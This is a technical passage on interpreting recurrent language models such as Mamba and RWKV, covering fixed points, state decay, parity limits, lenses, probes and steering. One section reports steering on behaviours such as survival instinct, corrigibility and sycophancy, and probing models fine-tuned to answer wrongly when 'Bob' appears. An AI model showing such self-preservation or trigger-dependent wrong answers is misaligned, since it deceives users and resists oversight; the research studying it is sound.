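With more than two classes, the geometry changes fairly predictably. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that the approximate fixed points of a network sorting news articles into three topics formed a triangle, with one corner per topic. The word "football" moved the state towards the sports corner. Four topics gave a tetrahedron. In general, N exclusive classes gave a shape with N − 1 dimensions, which they checked with artificial data for up to ten classes. The missing dimension is the total evidence. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the prediction unchanged, so the network only has to store the differences between scores.

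The number of dimensions depends on what the task requires the network to remember, which the number of classes only roughly indicates. Networks that predicted star ratings used a plane whether there were three classes or five. Its two dimensions corresponded roughly to how positive and how intense a word was, so one "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". When a text could carry two emotion labels independently, the fixed points of a network trained on artificial data formed a square. For exclusive classes, Aitken and colleagues could predict the dimensions from a table of each word's frequency in each class, without looking inside the network. Strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training) reduced the number of dimensions, so the data alone don't determine it.

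Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) found less regular results in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, where they trained small networks on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. By the N − 1 rule, the states should fill six dimensions. With 20 hidden units, capturing 95% of the variance took four dimensions in the plain network and the GRU, and five in the LSTM. The table shows the fixed points found in four networks.

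| Network | Hidden units | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These networks have three to five attractors, too few for each of the seven intents to have its own. At most some intents can therefore fit Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues' suggestion that attractors can be seen as the centres of the regions that represent intents. The states at the ends of sentences still formed seven clusters, each aligned with the read-out weights for its intent. The requests are short, so the network may have to answer before its state settles. If so, the path matters more than the attractor it leads to, and we can learn little about how the network classifies requests by counting fixed points. The number of fixed points also varies with the architecture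 and the number of units, so the mechanism looks less universal than it did for sentiment.

### Predictions about forgetting, drift and long inputs

A list of units might show which ones carry sentiment and which way each one pushes the verdict, but, like a circuit found on short prompts, it doesn't show how long the memory lasts. If the slowest direction has a time constant of 1,000 tokens, 84% of an opinion from the first sentence remains after 175 neutral tokens and 14% after 2,000. If the time constant is 100 tokens, 17% remains after 175 and almost nothing after 2,000, so the network's verdict on a long review should depend mostly on the ending. The time constant can therefore be used to predict behavior at untested lengths, but the predictions need checking on the full network because the linear approximation has errors.

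The analysis of "not" leads to a similar prediction. The word's effect fades within 5 to 10 tokens, so the network should interpret "not good" correctly but misinterpret it if a long aside separates the two words.

Drift is a different kind of failure, and Sussillo and Barak observed it directly. They trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, which came 5 to 30 seconds apart. The network stored the two values as a position on a plane of slow points. Because the plane was only approximately still, the state slid along it when the researchers left the network without input for 1,000 seconds. A memory that looks permanent in a normal trial would therefore be wrong after a long enough wait. They also added random noise to the network's weights, which made the output drift. The plane stayed in roughly the same place and the memory kept the same format,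 but q had risen at every slow point, so the network lost the stored values faster.

### Conditions that language models break

Several features of the text classifiers made this analysis easier. In each, the read-out applied a single linear map to the final state of one recurrent layer. The read-out was the only later computation, and its weights pointed along the line or towards the corners, so it is easy to meet Kaplan and Craver's demand for evidence that later computations use the reduced directions. Each network had one narrow task, and a few slow directions held the information it needed. Most words were nearly neutral, so it made sense to study the network with its input at zero.

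A language model breaks most of these conditions, whether or not the update equations of Mamba and RWKV allow such attractors. It has many layers, and repeating one token holds only the first layer's input constant. The input to the upper layers keeps changing until the lower layers have settled. The model also predicts after every token, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the N − 1 rule gives a limit too high to be useful. It may need to store a name, an open bracket and the topic at once, and a word that is neutral for one of these can matter for another. Aitken and colleagues accept that accumulating evidence can't by itself solve language modelling, though they think it could be one of the operations a language model uses.

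A defender of dynamical analysis can reply that the activity may still be low-dimensional for one task at a time. If a language model reads a review and then has to complete "Overall, the reviewer was", a few directions of its recurrent state might carry the answer. The work on classifiers gives this some support, because the number of dimensions in those networks followed the number of quantities they had to remember for the task. But the directions may be hard to find. Even in a small sentiment classifier, the directions that handled negation were not among those with the most variance, and in a language model much of the variance will come from things unrelated to the review.

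The reply also holds only if the present values in the chosen directions and the next token are enough to determine the next values in those directions. This was roughly true in the classifiers, because activity in the other directions died away quickly. A language model may keep information in other directions for just as long as in the chosen ones, and that information could affect how the chosen values change with the next token. A researcher could test this by finding two texts that leave the same values in the chosen directions, continuing both with the same tokens, and checking whether the values still match.

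## What the state equations imply about memory and attractors

Some facts about memory in Mamba and RWKV follow from their update equations, whatever weights a model learns. The equations determine the way old writes fade, how many attractors a model can have while it reads a text, and some of the running values it can't track indefinitely. How quickly a given model forgets depends on its weights and the text, so researchers have to measure it.

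### One sum with two readings

Starting from an empty state, the first three steps of the Mamba update give

h₁ = B̄₁x₁

h₂ = Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + B̄₂x₂

h₃ = Ā₃Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + Ā₃B̄₂x₂ + B̄₃x₃.

The pattern continues, so that after t tokens

hₜ = Σⱼ (Āₜ Āₜ₋₁ ⋯ Āⱼ₊₁) B̄ⱼ xⱼ,

where j runs from 1 to t. The state is the sum of all past writes, each multiplied by the decay factors of every later token. Applying the read-out Cₜ turns this into a formula for the output:

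yₜ = Σⱼ α(t, j) xⱼ, with α(t, j) = Cₜ (Āₜ Āₜ₋₁ ⋯ Āⱼ₊₁) B̄ⱼ.

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) treats the numbers α(t, j) as a hidden attention matrix. As in a transformer's attention matrix, the entry in row t and column j is the weight of token j in the output at token t. The table shows a small case with one state entry, A = −1 and B = C = 1, where the selection gate is 0.1 at the first two tokens and 2 at the third.

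| | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at token 1 | 0.100 | | |
| Output at token 2 | 0.090 | 0.100 | |
| Output at token 3 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 2.000 |

The bottom row shows which tokens the third output draws on, as an attention map would. The first column shows how the first write decays. It loses a tenth of its size at token 2 and most of the rest at token 3, whose large gate clears the state. The same formula is the solution of a linear difference equation.

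Unlike ordinary attention, the hidden matrix has no softmax (the step that makes a transformer's attention weights positive and makes each row sum to 1), so its entries can be negative. Ali and colleagues split each entry approximately into three factors: one from the current token that resembles a query, one from the earlier token that resembles a key, and one from the gates of all the tokens in between. A transformer's raw score for two tokens lacks the third factor. In Mamba, a token between two others can therefore weaken the link between them without contributing much itself.

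Each state entry of each channel also has its own matrix, and Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has roughly 100N times as many matrices as a transformer layer, where N is the number of state entries per channel. To get one map per layer for an image model, they average over the channels. This is convenient for showing which parts of an image mattered, but it mixes channels whose states decay quickly with channels whose states decay slowly.

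The formula is compatible with both circuit and dynamical explanations. The entries of the matrix can be read as connections between tokens, or each column can be read as the course of one token's influence over later outputs. Like the causal graph described earlier, though, the matrix describes only one text. Changing a token changes more than its own column, because the new token's gate rescales the weight of everything before it in all later outputs. The dynamical reading is more useful for predicting such changes.

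### How fast a write fades

Each decay factor is exp(ΔₖA), so multiplying the factors means adding the gates:

Āₜ Āₜ₋₁ ⋯ Āⱼ₊₁ = exp(A (Δⱼ₊₁ + ⋯ + Δₜ)).

The share of a write that survives depends only on the sum of the gate values since the write. If the gate stays at a constant value Δ, the share left after n tokens is e^(−|A|Δn), and the time constant is 1/(|A|Δ) tokens. The table gives values for an entry with A = −1.

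| Gate value Δ | Time constant | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens | Left after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 tokens | 37% | 0.005% | practically nothing |
| 0.001 | 1,000 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A few tokens with unusually large gates can affect how much of a write survives as much as the typical gate value does. If 999 tokens have a gate of 0.001 and one has a gate of 2, only 5% of the write is left at the end, compared with 37% if all 1,000 had a gate of 0.001. The result is the same wherever the large gate falls among the 1,000 tokens.

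All the state entries in one channel of the original Mamba share a gate, but each has its own A. At a gate of 0.001, the time constant is 1,000 tokens for an entry with A = −1 and 100 tokens for an entry with A = −10. A channel therefore covers a range of timescales, and the gate lengthens or shortens all of them together. Mamba-2 uses one decay factor per head, so all the entries in a head decay at the same rate.

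Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) reach the same quantity through chaos theory in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate, per step, at which a small difference between two states grows. A positive value means such differences grow exponentially, as in chaotic systems. They prove that a Mamba layer's largest exponent equals A times the long-run average of the gate for the slowest entry, and that it can't be positive. With A = −1 and an average gate of 0.001, the exponent is −0.001, which corresponds to the time constant of 1,000 tokens in the table. The proof takes the layer's inputs and gates as given, so it doesn't cover a disturbance that also changes the gates of the layers above.

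### One fixed point for a constant input

The update equations also limit which attractors Mamba can have. The argument below derives this limit from the equations, not from experiments. It uses two properties that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso set out: every decay factor is below 1, and each layer computes its gates from its input rather than its own recurrent state.

1. Suppose the model reads the same token over and over. The first layer receives the same vector every time. Its convolution looks back three tokens, so from the fourth repetition onwards the layer's gates, writes and read-outs are constant.

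2. Each entry of the first layer's state now follows the rule "multiply by a and add b", with a between 0 and 1. This rule has exactly one fixed point, b/(1 − a). Every step multiplies the distance from it by a, so the entry approaches it from any starting value.

3. As the first layer's state settles, so does its output, and with it the second layer's input. The second layer's gates and writes depend only on that input, so they settle too. Its entries then follow a rule whose a and b approach constant values, with a still below 1, and this also leaves them only one value to approach.

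4. The same reasoning applies to the third layer and to every layer above it, and finally to the prediction.

Repeating the same token therefore drives the whole stack to a single fixed point, whatever the model read before. For example, an entry with A = −1, a gate of 0.1 and a write of 0.1 has a fixed point of about 1.05. If two copies start at 0 and 5, they differ by 0.03 after 50 tokens.

This rules out competing attractors, which the one-number tanh network and Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network used to store their memories. Mamba therefore can't store a bit this way while it reads a text. The argument doesn't apply to the older gated networks, because their gates depend on their previous state, which makes the update nonlinear.

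A similar argument covers ordinary text. Suppose two copies of a Mamba model process different books and then the same long document. The difference between their first-layer states shrinks at every token, then the difference between their second-layer states, and so on up the layers. Each layer normalises its input, which keeps the gates above some minimum, so they can't approach zero and stop this process. The earlier books eventually stop affecting the states, though this can require a shared document far longer than any text people give the model.

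As a small exception, an entry stops fading if its decay factor is within about 0.00000003 of 1, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds that factor to exactly 1.

An approximate line attractor is still possible. A state entry with a decay factor of 0.9999 keeps 90% of its value over 1,000 tokens, so it is nearly as good as permanent memory for a text of that length. The line attractor that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in an LSTM was also approximate. Mamba's equations therefore allow the best-supported mechanism from the small text classifiers but exclude the one that depends on several competing attractors.

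The state equations also make part of the usual method unnecessary. Sussillo and Barak had to search for fixed points numerically, but a Mamba layer's fixed point has a formula when the input is constant. The eigenvalues can be read off directly too. Lower layers affect higher ones but not the reverse, so the matrix that describes small displacements of all the layers' states is triangular, and its eigenvalues are the decay factors, along with some zeros from the convolutions. Small displacements therefore die away eventually, but a displacement in layer 1 can first shift the gates of layer 2 and cause a larger displacement there.

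RWKV-4, RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 behave the same way, because their decay factors are below 1, act on each entry separately and never depend on the layer's own state. A dynamical explanation of how any of these models reads text has to rely on timescales and how tokens change them. This is a narrower set of concepts than suits a nonlinear network, and it gives some support to the view that weighted connections between components are enough to explain these models.

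### The delta rule

The delta rule changes one stored value and leaves others alone, so the argument needs a separate check. If the same token repeats under the plain rule without decay, with a key k of length 1 and a replacement rate β between 0 and 1, the value stored under k approaches the new value v. Anything stored under a key orthogonal to k is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, so it does not change.

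Every state that returns v under k is therefore a fixed point, and there are infinitely many of them. If the keys have 64 entries, the repeated token sets the state along one direction and leaves the other 63 unchanged. These fixed points form a continuous attractor, of which the line attractor is the one-dimensional case. However, a stored value stays intact only while later keys are at right angles to its own key. Real text produces many different keys, and each one that is not at right angles overwrites part of the value.

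Adding decay removes the attractor. In the gated delta rule, the untouched directions are multiplied by α instead of 1 at each token. With α at 0.999, they keep 37% of their value after 1,000 tokens, and a constant token again leads to a single fixed point. The same holds for RWKV-7 if its decay factors and replacement rates all lie strictly between 0 and 1, because for one repeated token, rescaling the channels turns its transition matrix into a symmetric one whose eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Each token needs its own rescaling, so this doesn't prove that RWKV-7, like the diagonal models, forgets its past when the tokens vary.

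### Generation closes the loop

So far the text has come from outside the model. When the model generates text, its output becomes its input. Each new token depends on the recurrent state, and that token then determines the gates and what is written to the state. The state therefore influences its own update, through a step that is highly nonlinear because the model has to pick one token from its vocabulary.

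A toy model with one state entry and a decay factor of 0.9 shows the effect. Reading the token A adds 1 to the state, and reading B subtracts 1. The model generates A when the state is positive and B otherwise. If the input is a constant stream of A, the state goes to 10 from any starting point, as the derivation requires. If the model runs on its own output, it has two attractors. A positive state produces A, which pushes the state towards 10, and a negative state produces B, which pushes it towards −10. When the state is at 10, a user has to insert seven Bs in a row to bring it below zero and switch the model to generating B. The toy model can therefore store one bit during generation, as the tanh network could without input.

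In language models, the best-known behaviour of this kind is the repetition loop, in which a model produces the same phrase repeatedly. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, analyses such loops as attractors in the transformers GPT-2 and Pythia. Sampling at a temperature T adds randomness, and the model leaves the loop when it picks a different token. Escape is less likely when there is a larger gap between the logit (the score before the softmax) of the repeated token and that of its best competitor. With only one competitor, the odds of escape at each step are e^(−gap/T). A gap of 5 gives odds of about 0.7% per token at T = 1, so a loop is almost certain to break within 1,000 tokens. At T = 0.5 the odds fall to 0.005%, and the chance of escape within 1,000 tokens is about 4%. Farid found that measured escapes follow this kind of law, and that the gap widens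 as the loop goes on and then levels off.

These results come from transformers, and the numbers may not carry over to Mamba or RWKV. But the dynamical description fits recurrent models better in one respect. Farid notes that a transformer's state during generation is its whole context, which grows with every token, so it never returns to an earlier state, and the loop exists only in the most recent tokens. A recurrent model's state has a fixed size, so it can return arbitrarily close to an earlier state.

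Many interpretability experiments give the model a fixed prompt and measure its prediction of the next token. The single-fixed-point result applies to those experiments. Findings about long generated texts may involve attractors that such experiments can't reveal.

### Which running values the updates can track

Parity, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, is a simple test of state tracking. On a string of all 1s, the correct answer alternates at every step. But when a Mamba model reads the same token repeatedly, its state settles to a fixed point, and its predictions settle too. At any given precision, the predictions after odd and even numbers of 1s eventually become too similar to tell apart. Mamba therefore can't track parity on arbitrarily long strings, though it may do so up to some length.

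Grazzi and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result. In Jiang's summary (*Refit the Probe*, 2026), linear recurrent networks whose eigenvalues are all positive can't solve parity, while negative eigenvalues let both Mamba and DeltaNet (a model built on the delta rule) solve it. If a state entry starts at 1, and each 1 in the string multiplies it by −1 while each 0 leaves it unchanged, its sign gives the parity. Mamba's decay factors are exponentials, which are always positive, so no token can flip a sign this way.

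Newer models get around this in different ways. Mamba-3 can rotate pairs of entries, and half a turn multiplies both by −1. The entries still fade, so a constant token still eventually leads to one fixed point. But if each 1 multiplies an entry by −0.999, the entry has the right sign and 37% of its size after 1,000 ones, which is enough for many texts. In the delta rule, the factor along the key is 1 − β, which reaches −1 if the designer lets β go up to 2 instead of 1.

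Peng and colleagues claim that RWKV-7 can recognise every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite-state machine can check, including parity. By the argument about constant tokens, tracking parity at every length requires decay factors or replacement rates at or beyond the edge of the range from 0 to 1. The claim about regular languages means that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

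Merrill and colleagues (2024) placed the boundary elsewhere by showing that state space models such as Mamba can't compute anything outside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. A likely reason is that each layer, when unrolled, is a sum of weighted writes that a computer can evaluate in a fixed number of parallel steps, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed depth. Jiang also reports that these models therefore can't exactly solve permutation composition, which requires keeping track of the order of objects as they swap places, for five or more objects. This result assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem in a somewhat larger class called NC¹, which is widely believed but unproven.

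Sarrof and colleagues (2024) showed that state space models can do star-free state tracking, which covers tasks that a finite-state machine can do without counting in cycles, and can handle nested brackets up to a fixed depth. One star-free task is remembering whether the last command was "on" or "off", which a Mamba channel can do with a large gate at each command and a gate close to zero everywhere else. Terzić and colleagues (2025) found that if B does not depend on the input, a single layer with diagonal decay can only do tasks in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter. This fits the earlier observation that a write's survival depends only on the sum of the later gates.

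Results from trained models only partly match the theorems. Jiang trained small four-layer models on parity, permutations of three objects, and bracket depth, using sequences of 40 tokens, and tested them on sequences of up to 120. A probe could read the running parity almost perfectly from Mamba's last layer, so the theorem doesn't prevent a model from learning the task at moderate lengths. On all three tasks, the LSTM and its relatives generalised best to longer sequences, followed by the state space models and then the transformers. The argument about fixed points would lead us to expect the LSTM's advantage over Mamba. But the transformers did worst even though they have no decaying state, so decay can't explain the whole ranking.

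### Measurements in trained models

*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used hidden attention matrices to examine how fast real models forget, which the theorems don't determine. Ye and colleagues marked where each channel's weights in these matrices exceeded 0.001 in Mamba-130M, which had been trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens. Some channels were local, with a reach far shorter than 2,000 tokens, while others were global and covered nearly the whole sequence. On 16,000-token inputs, the global channels did not extend their reach to match. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the exponential in the decay formula, which keeps shrinking as the sum of the gates grows.

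LongMamba, a repair based on this diagnosis, needs no training. In the global channels, it skips every token whose gate is below a threshold, so the token neither fades the state nor writes to it. Ye and colleagues choose the threshold for each channel and text length so that the total decay over the long text is about the same as over the training length. LongMamba raised Mamba-1.4B's average score on LongBench-E, a set of 13 long-input tasks, from 8.4% to 17.3%. In Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid with attention layers, it raised accuracy at finding a passkey in 32,000 tokens of irrelevant essays from 0% to 73%.

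The repair is good evidence that the dynamical reading is useful in practice. Ye and colleagues used the matrix to see the problem and the sum of the gates to work out what to change. The repair is weaker evidence that lost memories caused the failures.

A channel counts as global if the fraction of a write left after the training length is above a cutoff. For Mamba2-1.3B the cutoff is 5%, or a time constant of about 670 tokens. For Mamba-1.4B it is 10⁻³⁰, or about 29 tokens. A channel that decays this fast can't hold anything from the start of a 2,000-token text, yet the method works with this cutoff. Ye and colleagues picked the cutoffs by their scores on LongBench-E, so the gains on that benchmark may be somewhat overstated, though for Mamba-2 the average changed by at most 1.2 points over a tenfold range of cutoffs.

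The other reason is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In the unmodified models it rose above 40 once texts exceeded 10,000 tokens, while with LongMamba it stayed below 20 up to 60,000. If old writes had merely faded, the models should predict about as well as they do from recent text alone. The sharp rise suggests that some entries keep too much and accumulate values outside their training range. Skipping tokens would also help with this, since it removes writes along with decay. An experiment that changed the decay but not the writes could distinguish the two explanations.

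*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) uses control theory to measure how strongly each token can affect what follows. A token's influence score is the sum of the sizes of its effects on its own output and all later ones. This equals the sum of the absolute values in one column of the hidden attention matrix, although Mabrok and Zafari write that state space models have no attention matrices to inspect. In three Mamba models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average score in the last third of the layers was 6 to 11 times that in the first third.

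They also report a strong bias towards recent tokens, with little support. In one of the larger models, prompts with the critical information at the end scored 282 on average, against 254 for prompts with it at the beginning. These are averages over all the tokens of differently worded texts, so they don't show how influence changes with distance. Within a text, the prompt tokens scored higher than the generated tokens that came after them. That isn't good evidence of long memory either, because the score adds up a token's effects on later outputs, and early tokens have more of those. The printed algorithm also uses Bₖ for the write where the model uses ΔₖBₖ, so a token with a gate near zero can get a high score even though it writes almost nothing.

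Halloran and colleagues tested their stability theorem indirectly, by comparing the accuracy of pretrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when run with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Mamba's accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 or 0.48 percentage points, depending on the 16-bit format, and the Pythia transformers' accuracy changed by 0.13 or 0.41. Mamba's results are consistent with a stable recurrence, but Pythia has no recurrence and changed by similar amounts, so the comparison is weak evidence about the dynamics of the state.

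None of these three studies calculates a Lyapunov exponent for a pretrained model or looks for its fixed points, and none covers RWKV. The derivation above makes such a study fairly simple for Mamba. A researcher could let a model read several different texts, feed it one repeated token after each, and record every layer's state. Each layer's state should converge to the same point whichever text came first, at rates predictable from the decay factors.

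## Lenses, probes and steering

Paulo and colleagues ran the main test of transfer that covers both Mamba and RWKV. They tried three methods that had worked on transformers: steering vectors, the tuned lens, and probes for the correct answer in models fine-tuned to answer wrongly. They concluded that the methods largely work without modification and give results similar to those on transformers. Because all three methods use the residual stream, the researchers also built a version of steering for the recurrent state.

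### Steering through the residual stream

Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data, and RWKV-5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat. Llama was already a chat model, and they fine-tuned the other three on chat data. Their test questions had two possible answers and covered seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, short-sighted pursuit of reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One question asked whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

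Each question came in two copies, one ending with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter for the opposite answer. The researchers computed a steering vector for each layer from the residual stream at that letter. They added this vector to the model's activations, usually multiplied by a number between −3 and 3, and measured how the probability of the behaviour changed.

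Steering worked best in the middle layers. The largest change in Mamba was about 0.15, for survival instinct, and the largest in BTLM was about 0.2, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. RWKV-5 also responded less than Llama-2 for some behaviours, but more predictably. Its response had a consistent direction across layers, while Llama's sometimes reversed as the multiplier grew. These figures come from the best layer for each multiplier, so the effect at a typical layer would be smaller.

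Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because their memory is compressed into a small state. The results for the residual stream don't support this, but they do show that a direction computed from contrasting pairs of answers can shift a recurrent model's behaviour. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* describes another way to steer Mamba models, by multiplying selected activations by a constant.

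### Why the tuned lens was likely to work

The two lenses decode r, the residual stream after layer l, as follows. Norm is the model's final normalisation, W is its output matrix, and Aₗ and bₗ are the tuned lens's trained matrix and offset:

logit lens: Norm(r) W

tuned lens: Norm(Aₗ r + bₗ) W

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for an RWKV-4 model with 3 billion. At every layer, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

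Mamba differed in its early layers, where the lenses mostly decoded the current input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so a residual stream that has changed little since the embedding still decodes to the input token. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is also why Mamba's tuned lens had a higher perplexity than those of RWKV-4 and the Pythia transformers at the same relative depth.

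Paulo and colleagues expected the lens to transfer because it "only conceptually depends on a feature of the transformer architecture" that modern recurrent models share, namely "pre-norm residual blocks". In such a block, the layer normalises a copy of the residual stream, processes it and adds the result back. Nothing in this description refers to time. They also point out that other researchers had already extracted predictions from the middle layers of image classifiers with residual connections, which process one image at a time and have no recurrent state.

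The lens should therefore work on Mamba and RWKV however their recurrent states behave, as long as each layer moves the residual stream gradually towards the prediction. It gave a similar result on Pythia, which has no recurrent state, so the result can't depend on how such a state behaves. If a name is in the state at token 50 but the model doesn't read it out until token 80, the lens has nothing to decode at token 50. It may decode the name at token 80, but this doesn't show whether a decay factor near 1 preserved the name or later tokens rewrote it.

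This objection limits what the lens can establish about time, but the lens does show that in both families, as in transformers, a usable prediction forms over successive layers. That finding gives little support to the premise that the models have parts with separable jobs, because the lens decodes the whole residual stream without isolating any part of it.

### Recovering correct answers

For the probing test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B on eleven tasks with two possible answers each. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions.

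They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A logistic-regression probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. A simpler probe, which used the difference between the two groups' averages, scored 0.78 and 0.75. The researchers also combined the probes from all layers into a detector that flags Bob prompts as unusual. It worked slightly less well on Mamba than on BTLM (0.79 against 0.84 with logistic regression).

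The averages hide large differences between tasks. The hardest test is on authorship, addition and subtraction, where Mamba's own answers to hard Bob questions scored only 0.21 to 0.31, while the logistic-regression probe scored 0.79, 0.72 and 0.56 respectively. On sentiment the probe reached 0.97, but the model's own answers already scored 0.86, so the probe had less to recover. On modular addition the probe did no better than guessing, and the model scored only 0.59 even in the Alice prompts.

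When Mamba's output is wrong, probes can often still recover the right answer from its residual stream, about as well as they can from a transformer's. Paulo and colleagues did not delete or change the information the probes found, so this test can't show whether the model uses it. They did not probe RWKV.

### Deleting what a probe reads

Researchers often check whether a model uses a property by deleting the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs and measuring how far the model's accuracy falls. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang shows that the size of the fall doesn't show whether the model needs the property, because the deletion leaves the property in place. When Jiang deleted the direction that a probe used to read parity in a small Mamba, a new probe trained on the altered activations was as accurate as the first (0.988 against 0.987).

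Jiang gives an example in which a layer stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y from the second copy. If the rest of the model relies on the first copy, accuracy collapses even though y is still there. If it relies on the second, accuracy stays the same even though the model needs y.

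Iterative nullspace projection deals with this by fitting a probe, deleting its direction, and repeating the process on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing. In the example, the second round leaves (0, 0) and the procedure stops. Jiang deleted all the directions found this way from the running model, and for comparison deleted the same number of random ones.

The table shows results for pretrained Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which Jiang fine-tuned on parity and bracket depth. The loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears.

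| Task | Model | Loss, readable directions | Loss, random directions | New probe's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 0.89 | 0.01 | 64% |
| Parity | Pythia | 0.71 | 0.02 | 54% |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.71 | 0.10 | 49% |
| Bracket depth | Pythia | 0.92 | 0.42 | 42% |

A loss of 0.89 on parity means that a model loses 89% of its accuracy above guessing, which takes it from 99% accuracy to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Deleting only one direction at the layer where the information is easiest to read in Mamba had lowered its accuracy above guessing by 0.02%. By itself, that result would have suggested that the model ignores the information.

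The bracket results are harder to interpret, because deleting up to 256 of a layer's 768 dimensions damages the model whichever directions are deleted. The last column shows that the deletion was incomplete, since guessing would score only 50% on parity and 9% on bracket depth. Results also varied widely between training runs. In one small Mamba trained on parity, no linear probe could read parity after the deletion, yet the model lost no accuracy.

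The layer where a probe is most accurate is also a poor guide to where deletion does the most damage. On bracket depth, Mamba's best probe was at the last layer, with 99.0% accuracy, but deleting its direction there lowered performance by only 0.7%. A similar deletion four layers earlier lowered it by 46%. In Pythia-160M, the largest drop also came four layers before the best probe. Each deletion removed a single direction, so these results measure how easily a layer's encoding breaks, not whether the model needs the information.

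Jiang also found a practical problem in applying such tests to Mamba. The standard code returns a block's output separately from the residual stream it will be added to, so a researcher can easily train the probe on one vector and delete the direction from another. An earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake, which made it seem that deletion did little damage at any layer of Mamba.

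These experiments are stronger evidence for transfer than the probes alone, because they show that Mamba relies on the information the probes detect. But they concern the residual stream, often near the end of the computation. In another test, Jiang ran Mamba-130M on two sequences and copied the residual stream at one token from the first run into the second, after layer 23 of 24. This restored 97.5% of the logit difference on parity, although the second run kept its own history at all other tokens. By that layer the answer has reached the token where it is needed, so the test does not show how earlier layers kept the count up to date.

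Part of that work may not involve the recurrent state. Jiang trained small Mamba models with and without the short convolution, which gives each layer direct access to the three previous tokens. The models without it were 12.6 points less accurate on permutations of three objects and 6.8 points less accurate on parity, with no significant difference on bracket depth. The convolution seems to matter most where the order of neighbouring tokens matters. Because Jiang trained the reduced models from scratch, the comparison shows how much training can achieve without a convolution, but not how much of a trained model's memory passes through one.

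### Steering the recurrent state

In state steering, Paulo and colleagues compute the steering vector as before, but from the recurrent state. It is their only method that does not use the residual stream. According to the conference version of their paper, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), the state in RWKV-5 is the matrix in the time-mixing half of the layer, while each Mamba layer has two stores, the recurrent state and the recent inputs held for the convolution. The Mamba results may therefore not be due to the recurrent state alone.

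Steering through the state changed the behaviour of both models. Combining it with residual-stream steering had a slightly larger effect, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the residual stream already alters the state, leaving less for state steering to add. This is plausible, since each layer uses the residual stream to compute what it writes to the state.

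Measuring the effects as probabilities can also produce such a shortfall on its own. If two answers are equally likely, raising the logit of one by 1 adds 23 percentage points to its probability, but raising it by 1 again adds only 15. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of steering act through the same route. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination did slightly worse than a single intervention, which this arithmetic can't explain, but the response there was very irregular.

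The researchers also steered whole stories by adding a vector to RWKV-5's state once, at the last token before the response. Residual-stream steering instead adds a vector at every generated token. A vector for "use French" minus "write in English" made the model write its dog story in French. A text-message vector at strength 2 reduced the story to "U ok?".

The objection that the tools read only the residual stream doesn't apply to state steering, which shows that the state's contents can affect the output but not how long those contents last. The multiple-choice test depends on a single answer letter, so the added vector has to last for very few tokens. In the French story, the first French words become input for the rest, so the model may continue in French after the vector has faded.

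The RWKV-5 equation allows a test of this. If a matrix V is added to a layer's state, V diag(w)ⁿ remains after n tokens. After 50 tokens, 0.5% remains if the decay factor is 0.9, and 61% if it is 0.99. The decay factors are constants in RWKV-5, so a researcher could calculate the remainder from the weights, subtract it from the state of each steered layer after the first sentence, and see whether the model continues in French. If it does, the text already written is probably keeping the output in French.

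### A lens for the state

Wang and Reid (2026) address the objection about depth more directly in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* by building a lens for the recurrent state. They started from the Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives instead of the training used by the tuned lens. It measures how a small change at one layer would alter the last layer's residual stream at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. They calculated the same derivatives for the recurrent states of Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3.

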